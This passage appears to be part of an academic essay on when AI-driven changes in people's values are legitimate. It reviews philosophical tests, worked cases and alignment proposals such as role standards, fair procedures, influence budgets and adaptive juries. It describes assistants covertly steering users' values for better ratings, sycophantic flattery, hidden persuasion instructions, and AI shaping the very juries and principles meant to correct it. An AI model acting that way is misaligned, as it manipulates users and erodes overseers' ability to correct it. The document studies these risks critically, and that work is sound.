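A narrower test forbids deception and the exploitation of people's weaknesses. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a version of it in 2018, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how people decide. The test clearly rules out an assistant telling Alice that fast food is harmless. However, the canteen menu also exploits a weakness, and few diners would mind. An assistant could also pass the test while telling someone only truths that favor one conclusion.

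Sharma and colleagues needed a working version of this distinction to study conversations with Claude. They told the classifier not to count a conversation as distorting someone's values if the AI had helped the person express values they already held, or had corrected a factual mistake and their values had adjusted naturally. Those exceptions are sensible, but the instructions also excluded "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption". This leaves the classifier to decide which changes are legitimate, which is what a test of legitimacy is supposed to determine.

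### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), compares a person whose values change to a group whose members disagree. Whoever decides today does so on behalf of all the person's selves, past, present and future, and should give each of them some weight. In the later paper on nudges, he turns this into a test. The value of a possible life is

$$w_{\text{now}} \times u_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{later}} \times u_{\text{later}}$$

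where *u* is how highly each self values that life and the weights *w* add up to 1. A nudge is legitimate if the life it leads to scores higher than the alternative, using the weights the person would give before the nudge and again using those they would give after it.

Suppose that, before deciding, people give their present self three-quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying childless, so the nudge fails, as it should. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying childless, so the nudge passes, even though Pettigrew introduced this case as one where nudging seemed wrong.

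Adoption comes out ahead whenever the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight, almost entirely because the happy parent is so enthusiastic. An AI that could make people ecstatic about their new values could therefore get nearly any change past the test.

Pettigrew's view offers some protection against this. People need not give any weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and may give little to one they hardly recognise. They may also owe more to past selves whose sacrifices put them where they are, as he explains in an essay for Cardiff University. But most people have never settled on such weights, and Pettigrew then allows a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it.

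His reason for this limit matters more for AI than the arithmetic does. He accepts that nobody chooses all their own ends, since family, friends and the media supply many of them, but he objects to letting a government, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, decide what those ends will be. He compares this to party propaganda in schools. A company whose assistant talks a hundred million users into having children has a kind of power that a friend who persuades one person does not, even if every conversation is just as gentle.

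### Four cases

Applying the tests to the same four cases shows most clearly where they disagree. In the first, a music teacher makes an unwilling twelve-year-old sing in a choir, and within a year the girl loves music. In the second, a cult showers lonely recruits with affection and hides its stranger doctrines until they have broken with their families, and the recruits end up content. In the third, an AI assistant suggests rest whenever Priya, a young lawyer, is stressed. It never lies to her, but after five years she has given up hope of running the firm, sees more of her friends and is happier. In the fourth, AI does nearly all the work, and over a generation people stop admiring those who work hard.

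| Test | Music teacher | Contented cult | Priya's assistant | Society without work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own part | Passes if she can leave | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval beforehand | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
| No covert influence | Passes | Fails | Depends on the reason | Unclear |
| No deception or exploited weakness | Passes | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
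| Weighing selves | Passes | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Needs weights for different people |

The teacher fails only the test of approval beforehand, which suggests that this test demands too much, at least of children. The cult passes the test of approval afterwards and may pass Pettigrew's test, so neither is safe to use alone when someone can deliberately make people content.

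Priya's case is harder because the answer depends on the details. A good friend might have given her the same advice. She could have stopped using the assistant at any time, but people can redirect a change only if they notice it, and hers was too slow to notice. The assistant's reason for recommending rest also matters. If it did so because she was exhausted, she could learn this and still be glad. If it did so because training had taught it that relaxed users give better ratings, she might feel that it had sacrificed her career for a better rating.

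The assistant could tell Priya what it was doing, but it would have to do so early. After five years, she would already be content and would probably approve. If the assistant told her after two months that it had been steering her away from extra work, and asked whether she wanted this, she would still have the ambition at stake. Even then, she might not foresee where many small choices would lead.

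### Two stories with the same mathematics

Developers can't reliably separate acceptable from unacceptable changes of values by writing one of these tests into an AI's objective if the test uses only the scores. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's and Bob's cases identical mathematics, so any such test gives the same result for both, though many people would accept Diana's nudge and reject Bob's conversion.

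Pettigrew's weighted average also treats Bob and Diana alike. If their scores describe whole lives and the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, influencing either person scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50, compared with 10 for leaving them alone. If the later self gets more than 55 per cent of the weight, influencing scores higher than leaving them alone when judged beforehand, but this is true for both people. The rule can distinguish them only if Diana's energetic self is given more weight than Bob's converted self, and nothing in the scores justifies that.

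Carroll and colleagues attribute the problem partly to an incomplete description. Perhaps Diana installed the trainer because she wanted to get fit, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Developers could add these facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could record every fact that might matter or get people to reflect it in their scores. A fitness app might need only a few such facts, but a general-purpose assistant could need many more because it deals with health, politics, friendship and religion.

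The verdict on Diana is also open to doubt. Carroll and colleagues ask whether she might be right to want to be left alone, in which case nudging her would be paternalistic. People could accept every number in the model and still disagree about this, so more precise numbers wouldn't settle it.

### Whether legitimacy is only the judge's own values

A sceptic can say that people use these tests only to justify their existing likes and dislikes. People who love music call it education when a child learns to love it, and people who dislike a religion call its conversions brainwashing. Many readers will have approved of the changes in women's values that followed the arrival of cable television in rural India without asking whether the women had chosen them.

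Ammann's example of the jazz lovers is the best answer to this. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same value, so someone who accepts his change and objects to hers can't be judging only the outcome. The comparison also suggests that we can check for bias by keeping the method the same and changing the result. Someone who approves of the teacher's methods in the choir example can ask whether they would accept the same pressure if it were used to awaken a love of gambling. If they wouldn't, their approval depends at least partly on the result being a love of music.

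A stronger sceptical objection is that caring about self-determination is itself a value, and a rather liberal one. A devout community, for example, may think that children should inherit their parents' faith and that too much choice harms them. The objection is correct, and no test of legitimacy is neutral between all possible values. Pettigrew's test, for instance, openly lets people discount selves whose values they find abhorrent.

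But a standard can depend on one of the judge's values without depending on all of them. Ammann argues that people with very different aims have reason to protect self-determined change. Someone who didn't know their position in society would want that protection, and anyone who admits that people have often been wrong about morality has reason to leave room for correction. The devout parents also have a practical reason to agree. They would presumably be outraged if a company used hidden methods to convert their children to atheism, and a rule that protected their children from this would also protect their neighbours' children from them. They might still refuse the rule if they expected to control the technology, so the argument works best while nobody is sure of controlling it.

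### When nobody chose

The society that stops valuing work is the hardest case for these ideas, because it has no manipulator. Firms bought cheaper labour, parents praised their children for other things, and people copied neighbours who were doing well. Nobody lied to anyone or chose the outcome, so it is unclear how to apply a test that depends on who determined the change.

A change in values can be acceptable even if nobody chose it. Most European societies once admired skill with a sword and gradually stopped, and it would be odd to say that this wronged anybody. Much of what people now regard as moral progress also happened without society as a whole deciding on it.

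People's approval of a change in values doesn't help much in telling whether the change is acceptable. People who grow up without work will probably be content, but they would have judged by different values if they had grown up with work. They also have no earlier selves who valued work and could have consented. The people alive now could vote on the change, but Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that transformative experiences limit a group's ability to plan for the same reason that they limit an individual's. Today's workers don't know what a life without jobs would be like, or what they would come to care about if they lived that way.

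Elster's fox is more useful here, because it separates two ways the change could happen. People might say that hard work deserved admiration when others depended on it, but that other qualities matter more now that they don't. They could know that AI had caused this change of mind and still hold the new view. Or people who had lost jobs they loved might decide that work had always been drudgery, which would be sour grapes. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two by asking only whether people missed working. They could learn more by asking people who still had a real chance to do valued work whether they wanted it.

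Whether a change of values is acceptable also depends partly on what else people lose when they lose their jobs. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the same work-replacing system can be good or bad for people depending on who owns it. With narrow ownership and no protection for incomes, it may raise output while reducing people's security and bargaining power. With broad ownership, shorter hours and good public services, it may improve their lives in many ways. The paper also argues that the more an AI can shape preferences, the weaker people's observed choices are as evidence of their welfare, and the more it matters that they can contest and reverse what the AI does. If people were content under narrow ownership with no income protection, that would be weak evidence that the change in their values was acceptable, since people without power often learn not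 to want it.

Ammann's question about changing course can apply to a whole society as well as to a person. If most people came to want meaningful work again, they would need some people who still had the skills, and enough political power to make firms or governments act. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment implies that this power could disappear along with the jobs. We would have little reason to object if a society stopped valuing work but kept this power, even if it never used it. But no one person can preserve the option of changing back. A carpenter who still loves her trade can go on making chairs, but she can't keep apprenticeships open or make other people respect the work by herself.

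## Alignment through fair procedures, social roles and continuing revision

Alice's assistant has to do something when she orders a burger, whatever counts as acceptable influence. Some researchers no longer look for a single objective that would settle such cases. Instead, they hold constant the duties of a role, a fair way of choosing principles, limits on how much a system may influence people, or a routine for consulting people again. These proposals avoid some failures of a fixed objective. But an AI that changes people's values may in time also change what they expect of a role, or how they vote when consulted.

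### The duties of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding AI systems to the standards of their social roles, as we do with doctors. A good doctor doesn't aim to maximise patients' satisfaction. A patient whose doctor flattered them into skipping treatment has grounds to complain, even if they enjoyed the appointment, because the profession's standards already existed when they arrived.

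The people affected by a type of system would first negotiate a standard for how it should behave. Raters would then judge answers against that standard, and developers would train the system on those judgements. The assistant would still learn what Alice likes, but only because its job requires it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that chatbot training already works partly like this. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would enjoy, so the ratings are evidence about a standard.

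One proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant has four parts. The assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending one is best. It serves the person's values as well as their immediate requests, and lets those values change in acceptable ways. It respects other people, so it may refuse requests that would harm them.

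An assistant that met this standard might mention Alice's old resolution, ask whether she still wanted help with it, and order the burger if she said no. Raters would judge what it did at the time and wouldn't count her later contentment as evidence that it had done its job, so it would gain nothing by soothing her. Großmann argues for judging alignment this way, against a target fixed in advance, just as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known when they acted.

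The standard lets values change only in "acceptable" ways, so it still requires deciding which changes are acceptable. An AI's role makes that easier. Diana and Bob had identical scores, but Diana had installed a personal trainer, which is supposed to push people to exercise, while Bob's system had no such job. Roles help less with a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a trainer, a friend and a lawyer in one afternoon.

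Role standards can also be wrong. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten said they would usually not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. In a similar survey in 1979, nearly all said they would tell the patient. An AI doctor that followed the standards of 1961 would have deceived patients with cancer. The standard changed partly because patients and courts, both outside the profession, demanded it.

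An AI can't change such a standard in one conversation, but it might over many. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, most people already preferred a chatbot that affirmed them. If people get used to constant affirmation, they may come to think that a good assistant provides it. The raters developers recruit may come to think so too, since they are drawn from the same population. Großmann suggests that widespread use of AI could likewise make people more willing to accept systems that act on their own.

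### Principles from a fair procedure

Someone also has to decide how to negotiate the standard. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles rather than true ones, meaning principles that people with very different moral beliefs could accept on reflection. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account in which the fair process stays constant and AI is aligned to whatever principles that process produces.

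They argue that simpler targets, such as making AI helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance and don't justify the system to everyone it affects. Suppose an assistant books the last hospital appointment of the week for its user. It has been helpful and honest, but another patient now has to wait, and nobody has given that patient a reason to accept how such systems compete for appointments.

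Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested one candidate for a fair process, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Participants played a game in which members of a group gathered wood, some from dense forest and others from land with few trees. They chose whether an AI assistant would help where it would increase the total harvest most or help whoever was worst off. Some knew their own position when they chose, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing which land they would get. Across five studies with 2,508 people, those behind the veil more often chose to help the worst off, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. The difference came from thinking more about fairness, not from politics or attitudes to risk.

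The veil of ignorance reduces the effect of self-interest, but it doesn't remove values that everyone behind it shares. If AI assistants had persuaded most people that ambition is foolish, participants who didn't know their own position would still think so. A fair process can therefore treat everyone's views equally and still reproduce an AI's influence on those views.

The process also has to produce principles that a system can follow. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an exercise in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot. They asked for an AI that accepts people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and also for one not trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The paper adds that many principles are too vague to follow, and that the same set could lead to significantly different behaviour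 depending on the starting model.

So an AI can affect what a principle means in practice even if nobody changes the wording. Respecting Alice's autonomy could mean ordering the burger without comment or reminding her of her resolution first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points to evidence that principles conflict, or favour neither answer, in a substantial part of the data used to train models on them. In those cases the system has to interpret the principles, and auditors can miss how it does so if they check a fixed set of texts instead of the answers it gives in use.

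In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel write that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles. People would need to be able to give their views repeatedly, because those views are likely to change, and the article raises this as an unsolved practical problem. Asking repeatedly allows the principles to change too, but it also lets an AI's influence on people in one round affect the principles they choose in the next.

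### Limits on how people may change

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, keeps an objective but limits which policies the system may choose to pursue it. The system estimates what a person wants and believes, then predicts how each possible policy would change those wants and beliefs. It rejects any policy that would break a limit and chooses, from the rest, the one with the greatest expected benefit to the person's well-being. The limits stay constant while the person's preferences develop.

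They propose five, and the soothing of Alice could satisfy at least three of them:

| Limit | What it requires | Would soothing Alice satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's wants, goals, identity and values don't stay in conflict | Yes, once she no longer cares about her health |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't wish things had gone differently | Yes, because she approves |
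| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | Yes, if the assistant distracts her without misleading her |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline | Depends on the baseline and the limit |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about someone's aims, the more it keeps their options open | Depends on how certain it is |

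Bounded influence therefore has to do much of the work. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between a person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under the baseline. The system must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

where *B* is a total budget for influence and δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance allowed at any one time.

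The budget restricts lasting changes more than temporary ones. If an assistant shifts someone's preferences by 0.2 and the preferences return to baseline after a month, the shift uses 0.2 of the budget. If the shift lasts a year, it uses 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. A yearly budget of 1 would therefore allow five month-long enthusiasms but no year-long change of the same size, even recovery from depression.

The formula has two other gaps. Kanwal and Tran describe δ<sub>max</sub> as a limit on speed, but it limits distance from the baseline, so a person could move all the way to the limit in one day. Because the formula compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to push someone ten points to the left or ten to the right would also count as having no influence. Developers could fix the first gap by comparing each step with the one before, and the second by comparing the whole range of possible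 outcomes.

Choosing the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave open the influence budget, the baseline and the measure of distance, and accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They would require more of systems that have more influence on people. That seems right, since a calculator, for example, has too little influence to need a budget.

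An AI can't change the budget by changing Alice's preferences. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the system has to estimate how much they have changed. If developers train it to keep that estimate low, training may favour kinds of influence that the estimate misses.

### A jury that changes

Tomašev and colleagues favour adaptive alignment because, in their model, assistants with an outdated picture of their users hold those users back. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, offers a way to adapt with few resources, by replacing some of the judges and leaving most of the system unchanged.

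In the first stage, developers collect comparisons from many people and look for a small number of dimensions that explain how their judgements differ. Each person then gets a set of weights. In Freedman's test the dimensions were care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. A person's score for an answer is

$$R = w_{\text{care}}\,x_{\text{care}} + w_{\text{equality}}\,x_{\text{equality}} + \dots + w_{\text{purity}}\,x_{\text{purity}}$$

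where each *x* shows how strongly the answer supports or opposes that concern, and each *w* is the weight the person gives it.

One question in Freedman's materials is whether children should obey their parents unconditionally. One answer is yes, because God commands it, even if the father is harsh. This answer scores −1 for care, −1 for proportionality and +2 for authority. Another answer is no, because blind obedience leaves children defenceless against abuse. This one scores +2 for care and −1 for authority. Freedman gave a typical 16th-century traditionalist weights of 0.5 for care, 0.8 for proportionality and 1.2 for authority, so the traditionalist prefers the first answer, with a weighted total of 1.1 against −0.2. A typical 21st-century progressive has weights of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.4, and prefers the second answer by 2.8 to −2.2.

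In the second stage, an AI proposes several answers to a request, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the third stage, after values have changed, developers ask new people a few of the original questions and calculate each person's weights from the answers. Developers can then add these people's models to the jury. The dimensions stay the same, so developers don't have to retrain the whole system.

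Since nobody has data from the future, Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times. This table shows which numbered answer won most often under four voting rules:

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
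| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

Where the table gives two answers, the winner depended on the voting rule. For gender equality, the mixed jury chose the 16th-century favourite when the rule relied on first choices, and the 20th-century favourite when it used more of each ranking. The jury did not choose the 21st-century favourite on any question. Adding new jurors to old ones may therefore change the result very little.

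Freedman wrote the weights by hand to make the centuries differ, so the juries' disagreement isn't evidence about history. The test does show that the method can recover people's weights from a few comparisons. The estimated models ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true ones 86 to 91 per cent of the time. But the test can't show whether dimensions learned in one century could describe the morality of another, because Freedman supplied the same six dimensions for all three. Freedman concedes that researchers have validated these dimensions across populations but not across time. If people came to care about something the dimensions left out, such as the welfare of artificial minds, no set of weights would express that concern.

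To keep the jury current, Freedman suggests using only jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment. If the population's values move by at most δ per round, the gap between the jury and the current population is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With δ = 0.02 and jurors from the last five rounds, being out of date adds at most 0.04. A shorter window reduces this but leaves fewer jurors, making the jury less representative.

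The theorem holds whatever caused the population to change. If an assistant had made people enthusiastic about gambling, an accurate jury would be enthusiastic too. Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment is therefore a tracking objective with a vote added. Its advantage over a single reward model trained on everybody's ratings is that developers can see and change who is on the jury. The AI also has some influence over the vote, because the jury can choose only among answers the AI proposes.

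### Developers' own rules

Companies that build AI already combine some of these ideas in their written rules. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic sets a role standard by asking the model to consider what an exemplary professional would do in its position. Anthropic also tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and to treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude should consider whether people would endorse their reliance on it on reflection, and should avoid damaging the institutions through which societies debate and govern themselves. Businesses that build products on Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against their interests.

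OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec, which it revises often. The versions from late 2025 forbid models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis. They also tell models not to flatter users and to support users' relationships with other people. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life.

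In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. An assistant that slowly lowered its users' ambitions would probably not meet that threshold.

These rules state how companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues found Claude taking over users' moral judgements in conversations from a month before Anthropic published its constitution. Repeating the study on newer models would show whether this has changed.

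A rule against models having their own agenda also doesn't protect people from models that serve someone else's. In the basic-income experiment, researchers needed only hidden instructions to make a chatbot argue covertly with its users for weeks. And a company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, without the consent of the people its models influence.

### Who chooses the procedure

Großmann objects that a fair process moves the problem from finding the right values to defining the process. In Freedman's simulation, for example, the choice of voting rule changed the mixed jury's answer on two out of three questions. Somebody also had to choose the jurors, the questions and the dimensions. Role standards and limits on influence raise the same difficulty, because people must decide who may negotiate the standards and how much influence is too much.

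In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is lost in aligning it. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the software affects most have the least power to correct it. A procedure could be formally open to everyone and still give such people very little influence.

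Procedures also need people who are informed and reasonably independent. Jurors who learned about an issue from the same assistant may all repeat its mistakes, and AI can weaken the courts, newspapers and public consultations that would usually expose them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that technical work isn't enough. They write that if developers want to align AI with standards that "we" would endorse, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't reached an agreement, developers use the one people would have reached. But somebody has to predict that agreement, and if an AI predicts it, the AI gains influence over the standard it is supposed to follow.

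Großmann is right that choosing a procedure is a choice of values, but some choices are easier to correct than others. A system that maximises a mistaken objective has no incentive to help anyone discover the mistake, whereas a procedure can give people the means to discover and correct mistakes, including mistakes in the procedure itself. It doesn't have to be perfectly fair at the start, as long as the people it treats unfairly can find this out and change the procedure.

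That requires several sources of information that don't share errors, so that people can notice a problem. It also requires the power to reverse decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* warns that AI could otherwise lock unacceptable values into the public and private institutions that govern people's lives. A rule that expires after five years unless people renew it is easier to reverse than one that stays until they repeal it. But the right to cancel an AI system is of little use if no staff remain who can do its work.

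Contented users may also renew a bad rule, which is why it helps to consult people outside the system's influence. The gambling example, in which an assistant with stance *m* moved its users from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8*m*, shows how much difference they could make. Suppose developers repeatedly set the stance to the average view of a panel, and a share *q* of the panel has never used the assistant and still has a view of 0.2. The stance then settles at

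$$m = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8\,(1 - q)}$$

which gives these results:

| Share of panel outside the assistant's influence | Assistant's stance | Users' view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 per cent | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 25 per cent | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 50 per cent | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Even a few outsiders prevent the drift to complete enthusiasm. But independent outsiders may be hard to find, because people who never use an assistant still have friends who do. If outsiders moved half as far as users, a panel with 25 per cent outsiders would let users reach 0.73 instead of 0.60. The outsiders would also slow a change towards kindness just as much as one towards gambling. It would therefore be better to investigate when users and outsiders disagree than to give outsiders a fixed share of the vote.

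### Checking whether correction still works

Developers and independent researchers could measure much of this. To test whether a system has influenced the people meant to judge it, they could run the same consultation with heavy users, light users and people who had agreed to wait a year for access. Assigning the waiting period at random would keep the groups from differing in other ways at the start. The questions should include new cases, so that people can't just repeat an assistant's familiar arguments.

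A disclosure experiment could test for covert influence. Researchers would tell half the participants which information an AI had chosen for them and what it had been trained to achieve, then ask everyone to judge the issue again. If many informed participants changed their minds and the others didn't, the informed group's earlier views had probably depended on not knowing about the influence. If few informed participants changed their minds, the influence could still be unacceptable, since people can come to approve of it.

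To measure how much the choice of procedure matters, researchers could repeat a decision with a different jury, voting rule or model for interpreting the principles. If the result often changed, officials should explain why they chose the version they did. Recording which sources participants used would also help, because ten newspapers that relied on the same AI model for their research might provide little more independent information than one.

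To test whether people can still reverse decisions, inspectors could put a known error into a trial version of a system, such as a summary that always leaves out one group's objections. They could record whether anyone noticed, how long the error took to correct, and whether staff could go back to the earlier version without the AI's help. Counting successful appeals is less reliable, because a low count could result from good decisions or from people giving up on objecting.
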